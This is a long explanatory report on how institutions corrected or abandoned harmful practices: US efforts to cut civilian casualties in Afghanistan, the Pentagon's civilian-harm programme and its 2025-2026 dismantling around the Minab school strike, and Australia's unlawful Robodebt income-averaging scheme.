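Between 2007 and mid-2009, special-operations forces caused about half of all civilian casualties inflicted by American forces, counting those from strikes they directed. Pressure from the press and the Afghan government affected both American special-operations commands in the country. One, a counterterrorism force called Task Force 3-10, changed how it targeted people. The other received a new mission, with fewer raids and more training of Afghan forces.

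The study team judged the task force by civilian casualties per operation and by the share of operations that were "jackpots", soldiers' slang for capturing or killing the target. It concluded that a unit could reduce civilian casualties while maintaining or improving its effectiveness. The Pentagon has withheld the numbers and most of the description of the new methods, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

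Some of the methods are public. The task force worked with Afghan troops, who noticed cultural cues that foreigners often missed during searches. Special-operations forces also drew lessons from legal investigations of civilian casualties and shared them across their command, while in most of the military such lessons stayed with the unit concerned.

Figures for ISAF as a whole support the use of Afghan partners. Over four months in 2010, Afghan forces took part in 25 of the 78 coalition incidents that harmed civilians and for which records showed who was present. They had joined about 58 percent of operations. Incidents were therefore about three times as likely when foreign troops operated alone:

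(53 ÷ 42) ÷ (25 ÷ 58) ≈ 2.9

The team warned that foreign troops may have kept the hardest missions for themselves, which would produce the same pattern even if Afghan partners made no difference.

### Whether civilian casualties led to attacks

The case for the directives depended on insurgent math, the idea that killing civilians creates more insurgents, which was still a belief in 2009. Condra and colleagues tested it with ISAF's own records from January 2009 to March 2010. They counted the civilians each side killed or wounded, and the violent incidents between ISAF and insurgents, in each district for each two-week period. The data cover 4,077 civilian casualties, more than 86 percent of them caused by insurgents, and 24,937 violent incidents.

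Heavy fighting produces both injured civilians and later attacks, so simply comparing districts would mislead, as it does for the bombed hamlets of Vietnam. Condra and colleagues therefore matched districts that had a similar recent history of violence and a similar ethnic make-up in the same quarter of the year. They argued that among matched districts the number of civilians hurt in a given fortnight was largely a matter of chance, since a shell might hit an empty room or a full one. If attacks then rose further where ISAF had hurt more people, the casualties were probably the reason.

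Attacks did rise. For each civilian casualty per 1,000 residents, the matched comparison predicts 0.031 more violent incidents per 1,000 residents in each of the next three fortnights. An average ISAF incident killed or wounded two civilians, and an average district had 83,000 people. The extra incidents per fortnight are therefore:

0.031 × (2 ÷ 83) × 83 = 0.062

The population cancels out. Over six weeks the increase is 3 × 0.062, or about 0.19, which is roughly one extra attack for every five such incidents. The paper's abstract gives one extra attack per incident and its introduction gives six, but neither figure follows from the estimate in the units the paper uses. A separate calculation by Condra and colleagues is closer to 0.19. It predicts about one more roadside-bomb attack in the two months after an incident with ten casualties, or 0.2 after an incident with two.

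The effect grew with time. The estimate for the six weeks starting a month after the incident is three times as large, or about 0.6 extra attacks. The matched districts showed no such rise before the incident. In one of the study's other models, though, ISAF casualties that had not yet happened also predicted roadside bombs, which suggests that worsening fighting caused some of both. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

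The rise was confined to the district where the casualties occurred and came almost entirely from areas dominated by Pashtuns, the ethnic group that supplied most of the Taliban's members. Condra and colleagues took this as evidence that relatives and neighbours were taking revenge, since general anger at the foreigners should have spread further. Casualties caused by insurgents had no reliable effect in either direction, so harming civilians set back ISAF but apparently not the Taliban.

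Condra and colleagues found no lasting effect in Iraq when they applied the same method to attacks on coalition and Iraqi forces from 2004 to 2008 and civilian deaths compiled mainly from press reports. But two of the four researchers, Condra and Shapiro, had already found a short-lived effect there by looking week by week, in a working paper dated March 2010. When coalition forces killed two civilians in an average Sunni district, about 0.63 more attacks followed the next week. Attacks on the coalition fell after insurgents killed civilians.

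These results are compatible, because a one-week rise is easy to miss in fortnightly data. Condra and colleagues suggest that insurgents in the two countries faced different constraints. Iraq's cities held many foreign troops, so insurgents there depended on residents not informing on them, and residents could start or stop giving tips within days. In rural Afghanistan the Taliban was short of fighters, and recruits took longer to join and train. This explanation fits the timing, but the wars differed in many other ways, and the researchers observed neither tips nor recruitment.

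The Afghan results came out in July 2010, a year after McChrystal's directive. He had changed the practice based on his own judgement, his doctrine and a series of disasters. In Vietnam, by contrast, the military had kept spraying crops while it disputed existing measurements.

### The soldiers' objection

Many soldiers thought the directive put them in danger. The strongest doubts came from ranks below captain. Some troops complained that breaking off a fight let the enemy regroup and attack their comrades later. One said the military "makes us lions and feeds us raw meat" and then puts them in a cage. When pressed for specifics, most soldiers and Marines described delays in getting air support.

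The best-known example was a firefight at Ganjgal, in Kunar province, on 8 September 2009. Troops there did not get the air support they needed and blamed the directive. By November the press was reporting families' anger at the restrictions. The army's investigation, completed later that month, found that the support did not arrive because communications had broken down in the unit's higher headquarters. The directive specifically allowed force in circumstances like those at Ganjgal.

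Ganjgal is therefore poor evidence against McChrystal's directive itself, but the objection has more force against how other commanders applied it, because some added their own restrictions. One army brigade required a senior officer in an operations centre to approve any air-delivered weapon before it was used. In another engagement, a controller on the ground had used several 500-pound bombs against a compound without the effect he wanted, and asked for a 2,000-pound one. Staff in the operations centre shouted excitedly that someone had found a solution. An officer who had not been following the fight thought they were being too aggressive and told the controller to use a 500-pound bomb instead.

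Petraeus heard these complaints at his Senate hearing in June 2010, before he succeeded McChrystal. In August he issued a revised directive that kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but barred lower commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. In a 2016 article that the ICRC reprints, he and Christopher Kolenda reported that between 2010 and 2012 civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41 percent and American losses in ground fighting fell by 22 percent. These figures are evidence against the idea that protecting civilians must mean more soldiers die. But Petraeus was defending his own record, and a troop surge and territorial gains in the same years could have reduced losses anyway.

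The objection also raises a question of fairness between soldiers that the averages cannot settle. A platoon that does not bomb a house takes the risk that afternoon. If insurgent math is right, its restraint protects soldiers who would otherwise have faced an extra roadside bomb two or three months later, and they may belong to another unit.

### Outside pressure and military doctrine

*From Principle to Practice* claims that outside pressure had little visible effect until military doctrine changed. Karzai's experience supports this claim. His ministers said he protested for years while the Americans dismissed his complaints. According to Petraeus and Kolenda, international forces reportedly killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, 39 percent of all civilian deaths in the war that year.

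The dates fit the claim less well. In December 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps published a new manual on counterinsurgency, or fighting guerrillas by winning over the population. It already taught that civilian casualties fuel an insurgency and that commanders may need to accept substantial risk to avoid them. Yet civilian casualties from air strikes did not clearly fall until the second half of 2009, two and a half years later, after a series of directives and two notorious strikes. A change of doctrine was evidently not enough to reduce them either.

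Outside pressure had visible effects before then, mostly on written policy. The directives of September 2008 came within weeks of the Azizabad air strike, and attention from the press and the Afghan government pushed the special-operations commands to change. Commanders seem to have acted when they did because of this pressure, and doctrine gave them a military reason to act. The way troops fought changed greatly only when a commander with authority over the whole force kept asking about the results. ISAF had acknowledged the harm in writing in June 2007, so it took about two years to revise its practice effectively.

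The restraint on air strikes continued after both McChrystal and Petraeus had left. According to United Nations figures, civilian casualties from Western air operations fell by a further 42 percent in 2012, although the strikes killed 126 civilians, 51 of them children. In February 2013 a NATO strike that Afghan forces had requested killed ten civilians in Kunar. Karzai then barred his forces from requesting air strikes in residential areas, and ISAF's commander, General Joseph Dunford, publicly supported the order.

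The knowledge behind the change was easier to lose. In 2010 the study team found that nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for analysing civilian casualties or passing on what units had learned, and that troops in Afghanistan were relearning lessons from Iraq. The team, which was itself temporary, urged the Pentagon to make someone responsible for the analysis. The Pentagon did not adopt a department-wide programme on civilian harm until 2022.

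## The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, 2022 to 2026

The Pentagon was slow to put anyone in charge of preserving what troops had learned in Afghanistan. US Central Command, which covers Afghanistan and the Middle East, wrote its own policies on civilian casualties in 2016 and 2018. In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon to put a senior civilian in charge of a department-wide policy. The department's Office of Inspector General reports that the Pentagon named that official in October 2018 but did not issue the policy until December 2023 (DoD OIG, 2026). The office had found in May 2021 that Central Command's casualty records were too incomplete to draw lessons from.

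Three months later an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because the military had misidentified its target. Reporters exposed other botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes the Pentagon's next steps as a response to that coverage and to demands from campaigners. In January 2022 the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a reform plan, which he released in August as the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan.

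Little in the plan was new to the Pentagon. It drew on nine studies published since 2013, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the plan covered 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations.

### Specialists, a Center and a database

The plan listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. It affected operations most directly by placing specialists in the military's commands around the world. Fadel and Bowman (2026) describe their work in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*. Before a strike, the specialists might watch who went in and out of a building to judge whether it was a headquarters or a school, estimate how many civilians were nearby, and ask whether a smaller bomb would do. Some acted as a "red team", arguing against a proposed strike and looking for reasons the target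 might be the wrong one. After a strike, assessment cells were supposed to examine reports of civilian harm.

The Army set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 to train staff, do research and help commands that had few specialists. The Army was also building a database in which every command would record incidents in the same format, so that analysts could have looked for patterns across units. Commanders in Afghanistan had been unable to do this in 2010. Officials put the Center's budget at $7 million a year and the whole programme's at about $80 million, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026).

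Progress was slow even before the cuts. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (its inspector general's office gives both counts) and fully completed none. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee of senior officials did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Users found the database unusable.

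In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office advised the Pentagon to set goals and measures for judging the plan's effect, because some officials did not know what would count as an improvement. The Pentagon rejected the advice, although following it might have helped the programme survive. Without such measures, the programme's defenders had to rely mainly on the word of commanders.

### Cuts without an announced decision

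Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, soon polled the military's top commanders about the programme. He offered them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the staff cut, which preserved the most of the programme. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme.

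General Erik Kurilla, then head of Central Command, appealed to Hegseth to keep the programme. In a memo that ProPublica reviewed, his command warned of "decreased efficiency of U.S. lethal operations" because troops would misidentify more targets. General C.Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his deputy, Admiral Christopher Grady, also objected, according to a Politico report that Zougla retold in Greek in *Ο Χέγκσεθ αγνόησε τις προειδοποιήσεις στρατιωτικών κλείνοντας το γραφείο εποπτείας των αμάχων*. But in February 2025 the Army's acting secretary, a civilian, called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

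The Pentagon then dismantled most of the programme without announcing a decision to do so. In May 2025 it asked Congress to repeal the requirement to operate the Center, and in June its budget request cut most of the money for specialist posts. As of April 2026, according to DoD OIG, Hegseth had still not announced a decision. By then the steering committee had stopped meeting, and the Army had stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. One command had shed most of its specialists and their duties by March 2025. An official at another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. That was a sensible precaution for a single command, but enough offices took it that the programme stopped before anyone had to justify ending it.

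The Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon document cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Central Command's team fell from ten to one, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. ProPublica also reports that one person was left, but from an original team of 16. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of them. Estimates of the whole programme's staff range from 150 to 200 before the cuts, and from fewer than 20 to fewer than 40 after them. The counts may differ because some of the remaining staff worked only part-time.

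### What Congress's mandate protected

Two laws covered the programme. One requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and a senior official to oversee compliance with it. The other requires the defense secretary to operate the Center and lists nine purposes for it. Both were still in force when DoD OIG published its evaluation in May 2026.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, had responded to a draft of the evaluation in December 2025. He argued that the department was obeying both laws because it had appointed the official and the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general's office answered that the first law requires more than an appointment and that the second assigns the Center particular tasks. The abandoned database was supposed to serve three of the Center's nine purposes. The office recommended that the Pentagon write a plan for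 complying with the laws, but Colby saw no need for one, and the recommendation was still unresolved when the evaluation came out.

Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The Defense Department's inspector general had concluded only that the department "may not comply" with the policy that the law requires.

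Wes Bryant led the Center's harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out in 2025. He told Turse that Hegseth's team had kept "a thread of the program" mostly so it could claim to be following the law. Bryant is not a neutral witness, but Colby does cite the remaining staff in his letter as evidence of compliance. The Center therefore stayed open because of the mandate, but it could no longer do its work. Anyone who wants to rebuild it still has an existing office and a legal duty to start from.

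### The case for speed

Hegseth objected to the restraint itself, telling a gathering of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement." According to Fadel and Bowman, he had long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restricted those who fight. The Pentagon gave a milder explanation, saying it was reviewing how to organise the offices and would move their functions into the combat commands, according to natoaktual.cz, a Czech news site. That plan is hard to reconcile with cutting the team that already worked inside Central Command.

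Officials also pointed to Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 data sources to help staff choose and manage targets. In The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, a defense official claims that Maven offers civilians a "better layer of protection". The Center itself developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

The Pentagon cut the specialists while expanding its use of Maven, and at least one official now presents Maven as the better safeguard. But Maven mainly helps people assemble and process targets, whereas the specialists' job was to question them, so *The New Republic* goes a little further than the evidence when it concludes that Hegseth replaced the staff with AI. Software could do some of that questioning, but only if someone designed it to.

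The argument for speed is strongest at the start of a war. Officials planning the attack on Iran in February 2026 wanted to paralyse its forces before they could respond. Preparing a list of proposed targets had once taken staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If these strikes prevented Iranian missiles from reaching American troops or nearby cities, they saved lives that might have been lost with a slower process.

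### Wasted munitions and longer wars

The critics share Hegseth's aim of winning, and many of them are officers. The Joint Staff and the commands told DoD OIG that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties to deal with the consequences. They also warned that the cuts could damage alliances, strengthen local resistance, give the enemy propaganda and prolong conflicts. Zougla reports Bryant's example of a team that spends time, money and weapons on watching a man for weeks and killing him, and then discovers that he was an aid worker.

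On its own, the argument about munitions is weaker than it sounds. If a wasted missile costs $2 million, a programme costing $80 million a year would have to prevent 40 such mistakes a year to pay for itself. In a campaign of 4,000 missiles, that means reducing the share that hit the wrong target by one percentage point. The specialists might have managed that, but in a quiet year they could not have come close to preventing 40 mistakes. The case for them depends more on the wider effects of such mistakes, such as new recruits for the enemy, which are larger but harder to count. The study of attacks in Afghanistan supports this for one war, but it is not evidence about Iran or Yemen.

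Civilian deaths can also be concentrated in very few strikes, so a review that stops only those strikes can prevent most of the deaths. The American air campaign in Yemen in the spring of 2025 killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, and two strikes caused most of the deaths, according to ProPublica. The Pentagon acknowledged the toll in its annual report, but the report leaves out people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

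### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing United Nations and Iranian officials.

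The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

Strong evidence indicates that the United States carried out the Minab school strike, although the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Weapons analysts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump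 at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said that no one may ever be able to explain what happened.

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes because they were indiscriminate. The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

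The account of how the mistake happened comes largely from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from about 2019 should have shown the wall and the football pitch, so either the images were older than reported or people failed to recognise what was in them.

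The role of AI is less certain. Staff fed the site into Maven with its old label, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said some people at Central Command relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. On the officials' account, the error was in the military's records before anyone used Maven, and the danger came from people assuming that the software was checking those records when it was not.

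After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. This is modest evidence that software can do part of the checking, but software cannot find an analyst's note in a system it has no access to.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike. The officials attributed this to the staff cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The officials listed the cuts among the conditions that made the error possible, along with the rushed schedule, the old data and the reliance on AI. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

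The specialists' usual method gives some reason to think the programme would have made a difference at Minab, since the school operated openly and anyone who watched the building for a few days would probably have seen children. But even the original team of ten would have had about 100 first-day targets each, and little time to check them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials thought the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. Their judgement was about the year as a whole, so it does not establish what would have happened at Minab.

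The Pentagon has been slow to investigate the Iran school strike. It opened its full inquiry in March, and by September officials said the work had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had released nothing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence. Two defense officials told Turse that the Center's remaining staff could not investigate major incidents like this one, although analysing them was part of the Center's purpose.

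### How the correction came undone

In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a new memo with a single proposal, to rebuild the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, and move the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Nine commanders had chosen a similar option in early 2025, when they had to pick a cut. Officials credited the commanders with saving the programme, and Congress had been pressing to restore it since the strikes in Yemen and Iran. Hegseth had not signed the plan by 31 August, when Fadel and Bowman reported on it.

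Nobody had shown that the programme failed. When Hegseth asked the people who ran military operations, they told him that it helped them fight. He overruled them because he had a different view of what made forces effective. The programme had no measured results, so they had little besides their opinion to contradict him. The Pentagon had created permanent posts and a Center with a legal mandate to try to make restraint depend less on one commander's attention than it had in Afghanistan, but the defense secretary still controlled the staff and the money.

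The Pentagon spent two and a half years hiring specialists and writing procedures, but most of that work stalled within months once offices stopped spending and staff began to leave. If Hegseth revived the programme, the Pentagon would still have to fill the 70 posts through the same slow hiring process that delayed it the first time.

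## Australia's automated welfare debts (Robodebt), 2015 to 2026

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to identify supposed overpayments to welfare recipients and recover the money. The press called it Robodebt. The Department of Human Services ran it through Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Before the system started, lawyers at Social Services had doubted that its method was legal.

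The government now admits it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on this method. It claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest compensation. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Much of what is known about the decisions behind these debts comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

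### How averaging invented a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Human Services divided each total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,200 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she draws benefits. Her income for the year is A$15,600, so averaging assigns her A$600 in every fortnight. Suppose also that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight freely and lose 60 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The system then calculates that in each fortnight on benefits she received too much by:

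0.60 × (600 − 100) = A$300

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$3,900, although she owes nothing. Human Services also added a 10 percent recovery fee, because it assumed any overpayment was the recipient's fault. The fee would raise the demand to A$4,290.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned A$600 every fortnight, but it goes wrong for students and casual workers, whose earnings vary and who may need benefits for only part of a year. A trial on people with steady wages would not have revealed the problem.

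Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services also compared its records with tax data, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how compliance officers used to take the files with the largest discrepancies and often ask recipients and their employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department gave recipients an income figure and left them to disprove it. If a recipient did not reply, or the department found the explanation unsatisfactory, it recorded a debt.

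The woman in the example would have to prove, with payslips or bank statements she might not have kept, that she earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, perhaps several years earlier. Human Services no longer used its power to ask her employer. In 2016 Parliament also removed the six-year limit on suing for such debts, which the Royal Commission later recommended restoring.

The department could deduct the money from later benefits, seize tax refunds or take it from bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026).

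### The legal advice of 2014

Human Services described the idea in an internal minute in June 2014 and shared it with Social Services that October. Social Services' own lawyers replied in November, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, or in December, according to Kyrou. The lawyers pointed out that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might conflict with it. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

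Some officials at Human Services also had doubts. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Jason Ryman, a director, shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them.

In February 2015 Human Services sent a minute to Marise Payne, the minister for human services, and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services. It recorded Social Services' view that the law would have to change. Morrison, who had promised in an interview to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", signed the minute on 20 February.

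By 3 March officials had written a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging. They stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal, and the government expected the package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

In its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet paper. According to the Royal Commission, Social Services withdrew its objection because Human Services had apparently given up averaging. Because of the lawyers' warning, averaging was dropped from the proposal, but Human Services still built it into the system.

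### Complaints and the Ombudsman

Human Services piloted the scheme in 2015 and introduced an online version in September 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, received 331 complaints about the resulting debts between November and the end of March, according to figures given to Parliament. His office opened an investigation in January 2017.

Alan Tudge, by then the minister for human services, used the press to counter criticism. In passages Beach quotes, the Royal Commission found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about individual recipients to distract from the system's problems and discourage criticism. It also concluded that the system's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

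The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published his findings that April. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), he criticised the system's usability, its transparency and the department's planning. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported that he also thought the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". This is true when recipients enter their real fortnightly earnings, but it doesn't show that the debts were accurate for people who could not supply those earnings.

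The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled Glenn's office during the investigation.

Human Services accepted all eight of Glenn's recommendations. In April 2019 his successor, Michael Manthorpe, found "significant progress" in carrying them out (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). In Argyris's terms, this was single-loop learning, because the department was improving a process whose central calculation was unlawful. The government did not abandon that calculation until November 2019.

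### Why winning an appeal changed nothing

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard these cases in private and did not publish its first-level decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, Professor Terry Carney, asked the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and it left two of the questions unanswered in its written submissions. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt.

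The department's lawyers saw no grounds for challenging him. It therefore let that decision stand and went on averaging everyone else's income.

According to Kyrou, a judge who headed the tribunal when he gave his account, this could continue because the tribunal usually published only second-level decisions, and a case reached that level only if one side appealed. Recipients who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to. Later recipients could not read those rulings, and the department did not mention them to the tribunal, although government bodies have a duty to litigate fairly. In May 2018 an internal recommendation was against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

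From 2016 to 2022 the tribunal made 431 first-level decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The department cited the disagreement as a reason to continue averaging, though roughly four in five decisions questioned the practice. Some of the 431 decisions came after averaging had ended, too late to serve as warnings.

Losing these cases also cost the government little. There was about one adverse decision for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt, and the average debt was about A$4,070, so writing off 431 such debts would have cost less than A$1.8 million. In the invented city with the heating subsidy, the practice lost money because three households in ten appealed. Far too few Australian recipients appealed to the tribunal to have that effect. They also received their debts one at a time, whereas pupils in England received their algorithmic exam grades all at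 once in 2020, and the British government withdrew those grades within days.

The people in charge often did not know about the rulings. The Royal Commission found that nobody had told the head of the department about them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Some of this was the usual failure of information to reach everyone in a large organisation. But whoever wrote the May 2018 recommendation understood what a public ruling would do.

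### The court cases of 2019

The Federal Court was harder to ignore because it sits in public and its rulings bind the government. In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt there with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The department then recalculated the debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide.

Deanna Amato brought a second case later that year. The government dropped her debt as well, but it had already taken her tax refund, so the court still had a dispute to decide. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. A class action on behalf of recipients began the same day. On 27 November the government conceded Amato's case, and the court declared, with both sides' agreement, that her debt had no valid basis.

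Carney had made much the same legal point 32 months earlier. Losing before him did the government little harm because the ruling covered one person and was not public. Amato's case would have produced a public judgment applicable to hundreds of thousands of debts, which claimants in a class action were ready to use.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, and that Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June. Both came five years after the lawyers' advice.

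### What the government saved and spent

The largest cost was administration. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost to government agencies at A$971 million. It lists the promised savings as A$1.5 billion, slightly less than the Royal Commission's figure.

| Item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Savings promised over five years | A$1.7 billion | Beach |
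| Money collected on unlawful debts | A$751 million | Beach |
| Agencies' costs | A$971 million | Money magazine |
| Settlement approved in 2021 | A$112 million | Beach |
| Settlement agreed in 2025, at most | A$548.5 million | Beach |
| The Royal Commission | A$30 million | Money magazine |

Refunding the A$751 million only cancels out what the government had collected. The last four items add up to A$1.66 billion, so a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion has cost almost as much. With the refunds included, the total is A$2.41 billion, close to the "more than $2.4 billion" in SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, although SBS does not explain its figure.

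The true loss is smaller by an unknown amount. Some people answered the letters with payslips that confirmed an overpayment, and those debts were lawful. Money magazine notes that nobody knows whether genuine recoveries came close to covering the costs. Part of the 2025 settlement may also return to the government if claimants do not use it.

While the system was running, officials could see the money coming in. The government was liable to repay that money from the first unlawful debt, but it did not have to do so until recipients went to court. Robodebt is therefore a weak example of a government noticing that its own practice was harming it, because the practice seemed profitable until the courts took the proceeds away.

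### Harm to recipients

The Royal Commission heard from people who had received debts and from mothers whose children had died by suicide after debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Two of the mothers, Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, took part in the class actions.

Beach writes of many documented cases in which a death was connected to a debt, but he gives no total. Suicide rarely has a single cause. Under the new settlement, people close to someone who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if the debt "materially contributed" to the death.

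Under the settlement approved in 2021, more than half of recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50. Under the new settlement, people who had paid money towards an unlawful debt can usually take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Most others with such a debt can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

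About 125,000 people registered for the settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027. The first individual payments are due in mid-2028, more than eight years after income averaging ended.

### The defence of relying on others

Morrison argued that a minister sets the direction and trusts public servants to deliver it lawfully. He had a Cabinet paper stating that no legislation was needed. His defence has some merit, since no minister can check every legal opinion, and the finding against Withnell shows that an official misled others while the paper was being written.

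In the passage Beach quotes, the Royal Commission concluded that Morrison "chose not to inquire" and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. It did not expect him to do his own legal analysis, but he had signed a minute recording that the law would have to change, and a few weeks later the new paper reversed that position without explanation. He knew the proposal still involved averaging. According to the blog North Coast Voices, which reproduces the finding, the Commission also rejected as untrue his evidence that he had been told averaging of this kind was an established practice.

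Morrison claimed vindication in March 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had not acted corruptly. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he argues that the NACC's report also clears him of misleading Cabinet and supports his evidence about the past use of income averaging.

A finding that Morrison was not corrupt does not rebut the Royal Commission's main criticism, because an honest minister can still fail to ask an obvious question. The dispute about past averaging is harder to settle. Human Services had used averaging before, but the Royal Commission thought the department had never used it in the way it proposed for Robodebt. Three months after Morrison's statement, Beach still described Robodebt as an abrogation of ministerial responsibility, but he was approving a settlement and had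 not held a trial on what each person knew.

Christian Porter, who succeeded Morrison as Social Services minister, could have done more to find out whether the scheme was legal. The Royal Commission thought he should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it held, the Goulburn Post reported. The department had the 2014 advice in its files.

The assurances officials relied on were not independent of one another. Social Services accepted Human Services' assurance that averaging had been dropped, the Ombudsman accepted what Social Services told him, and Tudge then used the Ombudsman's report to defend the system. The two corruption findings concern the first two of these steps.

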